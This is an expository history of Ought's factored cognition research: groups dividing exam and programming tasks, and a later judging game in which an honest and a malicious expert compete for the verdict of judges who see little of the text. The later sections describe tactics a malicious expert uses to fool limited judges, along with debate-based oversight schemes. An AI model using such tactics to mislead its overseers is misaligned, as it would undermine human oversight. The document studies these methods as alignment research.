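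Elkins reached these answers by following a known design called the CEK machine, which breaks evaluation into small steps and keeps track of three things: the expression under evaluation, what each variable currently stands for, and what remains to be done. For the first expression, he had to separate the function from its input, evaluate each, record that x stood for λy.y, and look up x. The second expression probably added the case where the variable to look up is not the one recorded most recently. By the time a worker needs to look up x, y has a value too, so a worker reading the records from newest to oldest has to pass over y to reach x.

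Larger expressions need many more steps but no new kinds of step, so the two examples were enough even for calculating powers, where the number n is represented by a function that repeats another function n times. Elkins checked the result by reading the stored actions as code. This was better evidence than a long series of trials, which could cover only a few of the infinitely many expressions.

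The test worked because each step depends on the form of an expression and hardly ever on its contents. A worker who sees one function applied to another does the same thing whatever the two functions are, so she can leave them hidden behind pointers. But a worker judging whether a quotation supports a claim about a character in a novel has to read both. Each new quotation gives a screen that nobody has seen before, so it needs its own judgment. Caching could help only if somebody found a way to divide that judgment into steps as general as those of the CEK machine. The test began with a textbook procedure, so it gave no evidence on whether people can find such steps for open-ended questions.

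Caching also requires the wording to match exactly. A program that has stored how someone responded to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" will treat "What is the number of cars in America?" as a new question. Ought mentioned in its taxonomy that machine learning could recognise two questions as equivalent, but left this for later.

### Making Mosaic work for groups

In its July update, Ought wrote that it should perhaps have worked out the concepts on the command line before building a graphical program like Mosaic. It now expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic, and it intended to think more before building, perhaps with the help of throwaway code.

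Ought also thought it should already have run simple experiments with groups. These didn't need better software, because a manager could have handed out the tasks in Mosaic by hand. They would have been an easy way to find out how much harder a question becomes when isolated people divide it up than when one person writes the whole tree. Ought planned to try this with about five participants in the following two months, but still wanted to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with caching.

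The second criticism seems more important. Ought had spent months building software for a way of working that it had never tried with a group, and a few afternoons with five people might have shown which features the software needed. In the end, Ought did not wait for caching. By December it was running weekly group experiments in Mosaic and testing a looser way of dividing up work in a separate app called Relay. Neither app had any automation, so caching stayed in the command-line programs and did not reduce the participants' work.

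The web developer Zak Miller prepared Mosaic for these groups in the second half of 2018. He made it easier to use, for instance by having it turn any text in square brackets into a pointer, and added four larger features.

The first was a scheduler, which decides who works on which workspace. Ought had expected a human manager to do this, but the job was harder than it looked. The scheduler keeps two people from working on the same workspace at once, spreads the work evenly over the root questions, and makes sure subquestions are answered before anyone returns to the workspace where they were asked. According to Ought, the scheduler made experiments with several users possible.

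Miller also gave each workspace a time budget, whereas the plan from March had counted calls to workers. A workspace's time runs down while somebody works on it, and the worker can give part of what remains to a subquestion. In a workspace with ten minutes, for example, a worker might work for two and give five to a subquestion, which leaves three for reading the answer and writing a reply.

Character limits, which Ought also called bandwidth constraints, restrict how much text can enter and leave a workspace. They force people to divide up a question differently from how time budgets do. A fast reader can read a whole page within a short time budget and may then be able to answer the question alone. With a character limit, she can think for as long as she likes, but she sees only part of the page.

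The fourth feature was the oracle, a participant with full background information and an unlimited budget. Large trees contain many subquestions that people could obviously answer by dividing them further, and Ought would learn little from watching them do it. An oracle answers these directly and leaves the more doubtful ones to the ordinary participants. This saves a lot of work, but it makes a success harder to interpret, because the result depends on the assumption that other workers could have done what the oracle did. If a subquestion looks routine but depends on having read the whole text, the oracle will answer it correctly and nobody will notice that the division failed there.

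Miller's version of Mosaic was still a program for producing answers. In 2019, Ought began to study how people judge other people's answers. Mosaic was poorly suited to these experiments, so Ought started work on Mosaic2, an app that let a team specify how participants would interact. The team could run experiments on producing, judging or debating answers without building a separate program for each.

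## The first group experiments: exam passages and programming puzzles, 2018–2020

In the second half of 2018, Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, split evenly between Mosaic and Relay. The Mosaic groups divided exam questions into trees of subquestions, while the programmers in Relay worked on a puzzle one after another. Ought called all of these experiments exploratory. It wanted to learn how to run them and which questions to use, and to reach the point where groups could reliably solve simple problems in pieces. It did not intend the results as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition, and it expected this to remain true for at least another few months.

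### Exam questions in 90-second pieces

Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, roughly weekly, in November and December 2018. Each had 7–10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies AI safety) and similar organisations. The sessions totalled about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy and giving feedback. In six of the seven sessions, participants answered SAT reading comprehension questions. All but the last session had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

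The 15 minutes in Ought's original design would have been far too long here, because one person can answer such a question in 5–10 minutes. With only 90 seconds, one worker could not answer an ordinary exam question. SAT passages of the time had 500 to 750 words, which take two or three minutes to read at a normal pace. A worker with 90 seconds could read half of a long passage but would have no time left to think or type.

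Participants could discuss strategy in a chat during the session. In the second session, they worked on five root questions, which produced five trees.

### An invented example

The following question is invented to show how a tree grows under these rules. In a 700-word story, a woman's brother decides to sell the family orchard. The question asks whether she comes to see the sale as a betrayal, a sad necessity, a clever bargain or a joke. In the second paragraph, she accuses him of betraying their father. In the fifth, she walks along the rows and finds a third of the trees dead. In the seventh, she silently labels the ladders for the buyer. The right answer is a sad necessity.

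The worker at the root sees the question, the four options and a pointer to the story. She asks which paragraphs mention the sale. The worker who gets this subquestion can't read 700 words in 90 seconds, so she gives half of the story to each of two other people. They report that the second and seventh paragraphs mention it. The fifth mentions only trees, so the person reading it has no reason to include it.

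Someone at the root then asks what each of the two paragraphs shows about the woman's view of the sale. The answers are that she calls it a betrayal and that she silently labels some ladders. "A betrayal" now looks like the best option, so the group gets the question wrong even though everyone acted sensibly.

This tree has six workspaces, which take nine minutes at 90 seconds each. A more careful worker at the root might ask whether anything in the story explains why a woman who felt betrayed would help the buyer. Somebody would then have to divide up the story again, which takes three more workspaces and brings the total to thirteen and a half minutes. A person reading the whole story would probably have made the connection at the seventh paragraph, without searching for it.

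### How much longer the groups took

According to Ought, real questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition. The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried in the one-hour sessions. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

Ought did not specify whether the one to two hours were elapsed time or the participants' combined working time. If they were combined time, the groups needed at least 12 times as much work as one person, or 60 minutes for a five-minute question and 120 for a ten-minute one. At 90 seconds per workspace, each question would have taken 40 to 80 workspaces.

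If the hours were elapsed time rather than combined work, the ratio is higher, because more than one person was working on each question. The second session had 7–10 people and five questions, an average of 1.4 to 2 people per question. At that rate, the groups would have done about 17 to 24 times as much work as one person. This reading fits slightly better with how few questions the groups finished, because the second session had roughly enough people to finish most of its questions if each needed only one to two hours of combined work. But time spent on discussion could also explain the shortfall, so only the lower figure, 12, is safe to use.

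Christiano's scheme depends less on whether the ratio is 12 or 24 than on whether it grows with the difficulty of the question. A fixed ratio would make the training data more expensive, but developers could afford that as computation became cheaper. If the ratio kept rising, hard questions would soon need trees too large for any system to complete. Ought could not tell from these sessions whether the ratio grows, because almost all the questions were of one kind and took one person about the same time to answer.

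The ratio also combines the extra time caused by isolating the workers with the extra time spent writing everything down. The comparison Ought had planned in July, with one person writing a whole tree, would have helped to separate the two. The December figures instead compare the isolated workers with someone who reads the passage and answers, so they do not show how much of the extra time came from each.

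The isolation was probably also incomplete. If 7–10 people evenly share a tree of 40 to 80 workspaces, each person works on about 4 to 11 parts of the same tree. A participant who saw the root question early in the hour could later recognise the passage in a subquestion and answer with the root question in mind. Ought's description of the scheduler doesn't mention a rule against assigning people to trees they had already worked on. Participants who hadn't already seen other parts of the tree might have needed even longer.

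### From time limits to character limits

The 90-second limit forced participants to divide up the work, but it also made them frantic. Ought concluded that this might make the problem harder than necessary. A worker in a hurry can misread a sentence or leave a useful thought out of her reply. Such mistakes look much like those caused by missing context, but only the ones caused by missing context are evidence about whether thinking can be divided.

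Ought therefore became more optimistic about limiting how much each worker could read and write, for instance to 400 characters, which is about 70 words or roughly a tenth of an SAT passage. In the orchard example, a worker with a character limit could read about the dead trees as often as she liked, but she would still leave them out of her answer because nothing in front of her connects them with the sale. The experimenters could then be fairly sure that dividing the question, rather than haste, had caused the mistake.

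Character limits also have a drawback. Ought's original question was about short stints of work, and a worker with no time limit might spend an hour reasoning about 70 words. A group that succeeded this way would have shown that people can work with very little context, but not that they can do so in 15 minutes. Ought seems to have accepted this, since its *What we do and why* (2019) gives a character limit but no time limit for the later experiments with music reviews.

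### Oracles, norms and lasting teams

Because questions took so long, most trees ended unfinished, and an unfinished tree shows little about whether division works. Ought therefore added oracles to take over the least informative branches.

In the orchard example, an oracle could have hidden the group's failure. Finding the paragraphs that mention the sale looks like routine work, but an oracle who had read the whole story would probably include the fifth paragraph, and the group would get the right answer.

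Participants also needed to agree on how to behave. For example, a worker who doubts that anyone can answer her subquestion can keep trying until its time budget runs out, or return the remaining time for use elsewhere in the tree. If everyone keeps trying, a few hopeless subquestions can use up the root question's budget, but if everyone gives up early, the people above receive many poor answers and can't tell which subquestions were really impossible. Either habit might work if the whole group followed it, because workers could then interpret each other's replies. Participants proposed such norms in a shared document, but by December they did not consistently agree on them or follow them.

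In early trials among its own staff, Ought asked people to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It replaced this with a rule it called "no holds barred", under which participants could do anything Mosaic allowed. This made taking part simpler and results easier to interpret, since a group that fails while holding back might have succeeded if it had tried harder.

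Ought also wanted mostly the same people to come back each week, so that they could get better at dividing questions and refine their strategies together. In Christiano's scheme, the workers below the human are copies of one trained model and would share all their habits, so in this respect a practised team resembles the eventual system more closely than a group of strangers does. The risk is that the team learns tricks that work only for SAT passages.

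Ought hesitated to draw conclusions from the seven sessions. If pressed, it would say that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and time per question. But getting this far had taken repeated work on one kind of problem, and Ought thought it likely that the experiments had not reached the hard core of factored cognition.

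The groups had finished only a few SAT questions, so the confidence about them was a forecast. The doubt about the hard core seems well founded. An SAT passage contains nearly everything needed to answer its questions, and any educated adult already has the concepts. The sessions therefore did not test Stuhlmüller's main worry from May, that workers might need a concept that takes weeks to learn.

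The subquestions were also coarser than the ones Ought eventually wanted. To produce training data for machines, it planned to move towards very small steps that look more like algorithms for representing concepts and reasoning with them. These smaller steps would probably make the trees even larger. Ought also wanted to try other subjects and slowly increase the number of participants.

### Ten minutes each on a programming puzzle

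Relay, which did not use trees, was the idea of Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper. Goldhaber wrote the software and ran the games between September and November 2018. He and Owain Evans, an Oxford researcher who had worked with Ought, later described the games in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020).

The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short computer program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The player had ten minutes to make notes in a Google document and write code in an editor. A new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over the notes and code for another ten minutes. The game ended when somebody computed the right answer, which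 the website can check automatically.

Relay used the chain of workers that Ought had called iteration in its March taxonomy, before it chose trees for its main design. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would come up with if nobody made them ask subquestions. Relay was a looser test than Mosaic because every player could see the original problem. It tested whether people could continue work that was handed over every ten minutes, but not whether they could contribute without knowing what the work was for. Goldhaber and Evans noted that Relay would be less relevant if dividing a task into separate branches turned out to be important.

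The two accounts of Relay give slightly different figures:

| | Ought, December 2018 | Goldhaber and Evans, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 98 | 103 |
| Problems started | 40 | 40 |
| Problems with longer chains | 25, with at least five attempts | 25, with more than five people |
| Total time | about 47 hours | 48 hours |
| Problems solved | 4 | 4 |

Ought also counted 281 attempts, each a ten-minute turn by one player. That comes to 46.8 hours, so the figure of 47 hours is probably based on everyone using the full time. On the same basis, 48 hours is 288 attempts. Ought could easily have added seven attempts and five volunteers after compiling its December figures. "At least five" and "more than five" would normally give different counts, so one of the two descriptions is probably slightly imprecise. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

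### How the chains succeeded and failed

The quickest success that Goldhaber and Evans described was on a problem called Prize Strings, which three players solved by working one after another. A school gives a prize to every child who is never absent three days in a row and is late at most once. Players have to find how many different 30-day attendance records win the prize. Over four days, 43 of the 81 possible records win.

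The problem suits a relay because all the progress fits in a short note. One standard method goes through the month day by day. To extend the records by another day, a player only needs to know whether a child has already been late and whether the record so far ends in zero, one or two absences. There are only six combinations, so a player can hand over six running totals and a rule for updating them, and the next player doesn't have to know how anyone arrived at the method.

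Another chain came close to solving A Scoop of Blancmange, a problem about the area under a curve. After thirteen attempts, its answer was off by one in the eighth decimal place, the last that Project Euler asks for, so the problem counted as unsolved. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs, which needs more mathematics, but did not finish it.

The longest chain involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it probably failed because of one line of code. The problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The players' program used ten marks to record which digits a number contained so far. According to Goldhaber and Evans, one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The program would therefore leave out any number whose first digit never appeared again. The bug was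 still there when the last player finished. The program was too long and complicated for anyone to easily find it in ten minutes.

A small test could have exposed the bug. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets both conditions, and its first digit appears only once, so a program with this bug would find none. Ought thought three strategies had helped in Relay. One was to run tests of this kind. Another was to spend part of a turn making things easier for the next player, such as by restating the problem more simply. The third was to keep a list of tasks and mark which were ready to start and which needed to be more concrete. Ought thought these ideas were reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

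Players also found their own ways to cope with long notes. In the early rounds, some began adding labels in square brackets or crossing out old passages so the next person could see what to read or skip. On one problem about prime numbers, the document became so messy that later players spent whole turns cleaning it up and writing clear next steps.

A player who commented on the post remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes. Finding a bug was often harder to separate from the rest, because it could require understanding both the problem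 and the code.

The player's account somewhat supports the idea behind Mosaic. Relay did not require players to write self-contained subquestions, but turns were most useful when an earlier player had in effect written one. But the account is one person's memory from almost two years later, and the tasks that are easy to separate may also have been the easier parts of each problem.

### What four solved puzzles out of forty can show

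Most of the 40 problems did not receive enough work for a fair test of dividing work into ten-minute pieces, so the fact that only four were solved is not strong evidence against the approach. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that the problems would take one of their players 20 to 90 minutes alone, and expected a relay to be substantially slower. The problems received 281 attempts, an average of seven each, or 70 minutes. Fifteen problems received four attempts or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes. The other 25 received an average of about 90 to 105 minutes each.

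A typical problem therefore got about as much time as one person might have needed to solve it. If Relay had slowed people down by a factor of 12, as in the more favourable estimate from Mosaic, even a 20-minute problem would have needed 24 players. The success rate was likely to be low whether the relay method was merely slow or could never have worked.

The estimate for people working alone is also uncertain, because nobody measured it. Goldhaber and Evans began their post by saying that Relay was less efficient than having a single person do the work. Later in the post, because they had not made a rigorous comparison, they wrote only that relays of inexperienced players were "probably" less efficient, which is the claim their evidence supports.

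The volunteers' skill varied widely, and Ought thought that some could not have solved the problems even alone with unlimited time. A chain with such players may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the handovers. The variation also makes successes harder to interpret. On Prize Strings, for example, one strong programmer among the three players could have done nearly all the work in a single turn.

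Most players had little chance to learn the game. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible themselves and started making it easier for the next player to continue. The 98 players made 281 attempts, an average of fewer than three each, and a small number of regulars made many of those, so the typical volunteer had even less practice. Many turns must have come from people who had not yet learned to play for the next person.

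The players were also mostly strangers. A Relay player couldn't be confident that earlier players had made no mistakes, whereas a programmer returning to her own code has some idea of which parts she checked. Players had to choose between checking earlier work and building on it, because ten minutes was rarely enough for both. A team whose members know each other's habits might have less of this problem, and Ought had begun to run Relay in fixed teams by the end of December.

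A fairer test would have used fewer problems and given the same problems to people working alone. The 48 hours that went into Relay would have covered eight problems, each attempted by a chain of 18 players and by two other people working alone for 90 minutes each. If Ought had randomly assigned volunteers to chains or solo work, differences in skill would have tended to even out. Eight problems would still have been too few for a precise estimate, but a large difference between the chains and the solo workers would have been visible.

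Goldhaber said in reply to a comment on the post that he didn't think there was much to conclude about the larger scientific question. The groups had found the problems hard, and he could not tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. If the games had gone easily, Ought might have held competitions between teams to find the best strategies.

Goldhaber thought he had learned more about design. He wanted software that would let one player hide details from the next and reveal them only when needed. He also thought people should first decide what each piece of work should produce, because this makes the piece easier to do and to combine with others. Mosaic's pointers already let people hide and reveal details this way, and its subquestions encouraged them to decide first what each piece should produce. Goldhaber and Evans decided not to continue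 with Relay.

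## From answering questions to judging experts, 2019

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to judge other people's answers. In a comment soon afterwards, Stuhlmüller explained the switch in terms of Christiano's training scheme. The earlier experiments corresponded to training the AI system by imitation, and the new ones to training by reinforcement learning, with the group's judgments as the reward.

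He called this the biggest of many recent changes. Ought had kept its experiments small and changed them from week to week, because it wanted feedback on the set-up more than it wanted data. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and run one version on a large scale. Ought learned little from Relay's 48 hours of play about whether people can divide up thinking, which supports his view.

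### Why Ought switched

Ought gave four reasons for the change in its October 2019 update. One was that a group shouldn't have to work out an answer from small pieces if an expert can already give a good one. In factored evaluation, a physicist can use her trained intuition, or a neural network can reach an answer in a way nobody can follow, and the group only has to check the result. This partly avoids the problem of concepts that take weeks to learn, because an expert who has already learned them can take part. But the judges still haven't learned the concepts, and they may need them to tell whether the physicist is right.

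Ought also expected that checking an answer would often be easier than finding one, and gave Sudoku as an example. A finished grid is right if it keeps the printed digits and each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Twenty-seven people could each check one row, column or box without seeing the rest, but they couldn't solve the puzzle that way.

There is no standard list of things to check in an answer to an open-ended question. In his talk at EA Global in June 2019, Stuhlmüller imagined someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the possible complications outweigh the benefits. Another recommends it because it will save money and time over ten years. A person with no medical knowledge can't tell which answer is better by reading them. She has to work out what to check, which may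 be nearly as hard as answering the question.

Ought also moved toward judging experts because of the size of the trees of subquestions. Oracles could take over whole branches, but somebody then had to decide which subquestions to leave to the other participants. Ought considered giving this choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a case where dividing the question fails.

In the orchard example, an adversary would challenge the oracle's list of relevant paragraphs, because he would expect workers who see only part of the story to leave the dead trees out. Workers with little context would then have to settle the dispute between the adversary and the well-informed oracle. If the adversary also proposes his own answer and the workers choose between the two, they are doing factored evaluation.

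Ought's remaining reason concerned training. Training a system to imitate a group's answers requires a way to measure how close each attempt comes, and counting shared words can favor the wrong attempt. Suppose the group answers that a reviewer admires an album but finds it too long. A system that can't yet reproduce this exactly might write that she admires the album but finds it too short, or that she likes it but would have cut a few songs. The first attempt shares more words with the group's answer, but the second is correct. Having a group compare the two attempts provides the measure that training needs.

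A system trained to get the highest reward will find any wrong answers that judges tend to accept, whereas training a system to copy good answers gives it no particular push toward them. Experiments on judging therefore need somebody who tries hard to fool the judges. Ought did not give up on factored generation altogether. It expected that finished systems would probably combine it with judging or use some other mechanism.

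### The rules of the game

The root question was what the author of an album review on the music site Pitchfork thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about 110 words, so she couldn't read the whole review. Two experts could read all of it, and each gave her an answer. One expert was honest, while the other was malicious and tried to get her to accept a plausible but wrong answer. She didn't know which was which, and she could ask them up to six questions before choosing.

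Every question started a new game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge decided which answer was the honest one. She had the same character limit and could ask up to six questions, each of which went to another judge. A branch of the tree ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

The experts could not lie about quotations from the review or where they appeared in it, but the malicious expert could misrepresent what a sentence meant.

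When an audience member asked why the experts would tell the truth, Stuhlmüller described their instructions. Ought told the honest expert to read the text and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the malicious expert to find an answer that seemed plausible but would be clearly wrong to anyone who read the whole text. The malicious expert's reward depended on tricking the judge. The honest expert got no reward for winning, though Stuhlmüller said that in the long run there should be one. The experiments therefore tested whether the honest answer wins, which has to be true before a reward for winning can encourage honesty. They didn't test whether incentives make experts honest.

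Ought wanted the honest answer to win however capable the malicious expert was. It could not test this directly, because a person playing the malicious expert might miss the most effective lies. Rohin Shah, who summarised the update for the Alignment Newsletter, explained that Ought gave the malicious expert many advantages over the honest one, to imitate a much stronger opponent. A win for the honest expert is therefore better evidence, but a loss is harder to interpret, because the honest expert might have won on equal terms.

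Ought paid contractors $25 an hour and let them take their turns at any time of day. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. The Mosaic and Relay experiments together had used about 100 hours in the whole second half of 2018.

### From an aircraft carrier made of ice to two quotations

In his June talk, Stuhlmüller followed one question from the root of a tree to the bottom. It concerned a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The root question was whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. The two answers were that it could not, because the approach had fundamental problems, and that it could have if military commanders had not opposed it. Someone who hasn't read the article has no reason to prefer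 either answer.

The root judge asks for the best argument that the project could have worked. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved people can build a boat out of pykrete. She then asks how strong this argument is, and the question goes to a second judge.

The second judge also sees two answers. According to one, the argument is strong, while according to the other, some claims refute it, such as that the *MythBusters* team did not think pykrete would work on a large scale. She asks whether this claim would refute the argument if true, and learns that it would. She then asks whether the claim is true.

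A third judge gets that question, with two answers that quote different parts of the article. In one quotation, the team concludes that pykrete is bulletproof. In the other, the team has built a small boat but doubts that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The third judge chooses the second quotation without asking anything, and she can do this without knowing what Project Habakkuk was.

Her decision goes back up the tree to the second judge, who learns that the claim is true and decides that the argument is weak. The root judge then learns that the best argument for one answer has failed, so she chooses the other answer, which is that the project could not have worked.

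The root judge relies heavily on having seen the best argument. If the project really could have worked, the malicious expert would want to offer a feeble argument as the best one for that answer, so that he could refute it afterwards. The honest expert would offer a better argument, and the judge of that question would have to recognise that it was better. Stuhlmüller presented the question about the best argument as one that would help, not as the ideal strategy.

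### Christiano's argument for honest answers

Christiano argued publicly for these experiments in 2019, in a post asking people to work for Ought or donate to it. Ought quoted him calling it "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment". He described the problem as one of hiring, where somebody wants to pay experts to work on a hard problem but can't tell good work from bad. She could split the job of judging their work into smaller pieces and give these to other experts. They would also need a reason to do good work, and Christiano proposed using the same method again.

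The argument that this can work starts at the bottom of the tree. Suppose judges who decide without asking subquestions always pick the better answer. An expert who wants to win then has to give good answers to the questions these judges decide, whatever else he cares about. A judge one level up can therefore rely on the answers to her subquestions. If she chooses correctly when those answers are correct, the experts have to give good answers at her level too, and so on up to the root.

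For the laser surgery question, Stuhlmüller suggested first asking which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. Anyone can check two rival answers by reading the posts. Once judges can rely on such answers, they can use them to judge answers to harder questions, such as which option to choose given how the options compare on those factors.

If the judges at the bottom can be fooled, however, the judges above them may reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because they are reasoning from false answers. In the Habakkuk tree, one wrong choice between two quotations would have reversed the result at the root. A malicious expert will steer the game towards the questions the bottom judges get wrong, so it isn't enough for them to be right most of the time.

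The judges in the middle also have to ask questions whose answers show which choice is right. A judge could receive six correct answers and still choose wrongly because she needed to ask about something else.

One reader of Christiano's post asked whether economists and others who study institutions had already solved this problem. Christiano replied that economists usually assume an employer can eventually find out how things turned out, at least in part or at some cost. He thought that institutions in practice rely on a trusted expert, on someone trustworthy who can follow an expert's explanation, or on seeing later what worked. He didn't know of any that did well without at least one of these, and he expected people overseeing powerful AI might have none.

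Factored evaluation was a major part of Christiano's best guess about how to align AI. It might eventually involve training AI systems to take over the participants' roles in Ought's game. He wanted the game to work well with large groups of people before AI systems were powerful enough to play it. He also expected to learn enough along the way to substantially revise or reject the scheme.

Vaniver (2019), a writer on the AI Alignment Forum, was more doubtful about Christiano's approach in general. Vaniver had once thought Christiano hoped that many small aligned pieces would add up to a large aligned system, but now thought he hoped that incentives would make the small pieces honest. Vaniver objected that the approach had no satisfying "grounding", meaning something outside the system that keeps its training on course. People can find out how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, but it is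 much harder to find out which way of thinking produces the best estimates of such things. A system that uses its own way of thinking to judge that way of thinking may preserve its blind spots.

The quotations in Ought's game partly address this objection because they establish what the review says. But the group still has only the judgment of people who have seen very little of the review to decide whether a quotation supports a claim and whether a judge has asked the right question.

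### How the game differs from debate

Ought's game resembles a proposal that OpenAI researchers had published the year before. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

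The systems discuss the beaches or the weather only if one of them predicts it can win on that point. A debate therefore follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues argued that if both sides play well, this line is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

In January 2020 Ought said the main difference from debate was that its judges assessed one step at a time, as they already had in the game with album reviews. Debate judges usually look at the whole exchange before choosing a winner. In the Habakkuk case, a debate judge would read about the carrier, the television programme and the doubts about scale, and might notice that the experts had spent the whole exchange on the programme and hardly mentioned the engineering. The judge who chose between the two quotations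 had no chance to notice this.

In return, Ought's method allows arguments that are too long for any one person to read. Irving and colleagues had also considered this case, imagining a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle very hard questions, much as an amateur can establish who won a game of Go by checking that each move was legal and counting the final score. But they thought people restricted this way might be weaker judges or make more mistakes. Ought's experiments put people in roughly this position.

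The two methods also differ in who decides what to look at. Debaters know the subject and choose which points to raise, while the judge in Ought's game has to think of useful questions about a text she has hardly seen. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage of debate, which could still work when no human could come up with good enough subquestions. They suggested that amplification could close the gap by training the system that asks the questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers. Christiano and Irving thought debate and amplification were so similar that probably either both would work or neither would.

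### Two months without an answer

If every judge uses all six questions and there are three levels below the root, the tree needs

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judgments.

The experts also have to write two answers to each of the 259 questions, or 518 in total. If every judge reads as much as allowed, together they read about 168,000 characters, equivalent to reading a 5,000-character review more than 30 times. A fourth level would bring the number of judgments to 1,555.

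Judges didn't have to use all their questions, but Ought acknowledged in its October update that trees also became too large in factored evaluation. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on a tree for over two months without choosing an answer at the root. They asked 42 subquestions and worked on 195 assignments, or about four and a half for each question, including the root. A question needs at least three assignments, two for the experts' answers and one for the judge. It needs more if the judge asks a subquestion, because somebody has to return to the original question when the answer arrives.

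A tree in which every judge asks six questions reaches 42 subquestions with only two levels below the root. Ought did not report the shape of its tree, which may have been narrower and deeper.

The tree probably took so long because people had to wait for one another. A judge can't decide until her subquestions have answers, the judges of those subquestions may be waiting too, and each person took their turn when it suited them. The amount of work can't fully explain the delay. Even at half an hour each, 195 assignments would take less than 100 hours, and by October Ought's participants were working more than that every week.

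### Following only the most interesting branch

Ought responded to the unfinished trees with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and yield to each other's answers everywhere else. With three levels below the root, the group needs four judgments instead of 259. Shah compared this to debate, which also follows only one line of argument.

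With the shortcut, most of the judging never takes place. A finished game shows whether the judges chose correctly along one path, but not how they would have done on the others. The shortcut also relies on the experts to pick the right path. If the honest expert doesn't see where the judges are likely to go wrong, the game won't test them there.

Whether one path is enough also depends on the kind of argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) later analysed this mathematically for debates between AI systems. In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater called Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If her opponent, Bob, checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a paper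 that doesn't support the claim. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

A similar calculation applies when each paper's support depends on further claims. If every claim in a tree splits into q subclaims, a tree with d levels has qᵈ claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how easily a few errors among the subclaims can change the conclusion. It is 4 when Alice claims support from two thirds of the papers. If Bob chooses his path down the tree at random in the right proportions, he finds a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. A tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie with one random path. With about 300 paths, he would catch it with 99%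 probability. Under their rules, Alice loses if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Bob needs many random paths because he doesn't know where the lie is. Ought's honest expert had read the whole review and could often go straight to the lie, so a single path made more sense in this game than it would for an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. A single path still suits some reviews better than others. If the malicious expert claims that the reviewer hated the singing, one quotation may be enough to refute him. If the review is lukewarm only because many small remarks add up, no single path will show this. Irving and colleagues noted the same difficulty with arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if somebody has overstated it.

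### The strategies participants tried

Ought had hoped that a clear set of rules, with feedback on who won, would be enough for participants to discover good strategies by themselves. It concluded that this was not the best way to find them. Participants did develop some interesting tactics, but many of these worked only under the particular rules of the game or only for Pitchfork reviews. Ought's own staff found it hard to come up with strategies as well. The October update described four:

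| Strategy | Devised by | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Claim Validation | Erol Can Akbaba | Splits each answer into separate claims, then asks for evidence for each and for arguments about whose evidence is better |
| Malicious Credences | Liam Donovan | Asks how probable the experts think it is that each answer is better, which parts are likely to mislead, and what evidence would help her most |
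| What procedure should I use? | Paul Christiano and William Saunders | Asks the experts how she should decide between the answers, then follows that procedure |
| Factored Justification, or Factored Explanation | William Saunders; Mati Roy | Asks for a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, then checks both |

Ought did not think any of these was enough on its own, though it hoped to build on all of them. It did not analyse them one by one, but each leaves the malicious expert a way to win. He can mislead the judge using only true claims by leaving out a sentence that would change the answer's meaning, so checking the claims separately may not expose him. He can state any probabilities he likes. When the judge asks for a procedure, he will propose one that favours his answer, so she must choose between two procedures before choosing between the answers. Choosing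 between procedures may be easier, since people can sometimes recognise a fair one without knowing the subject, but it may not be.

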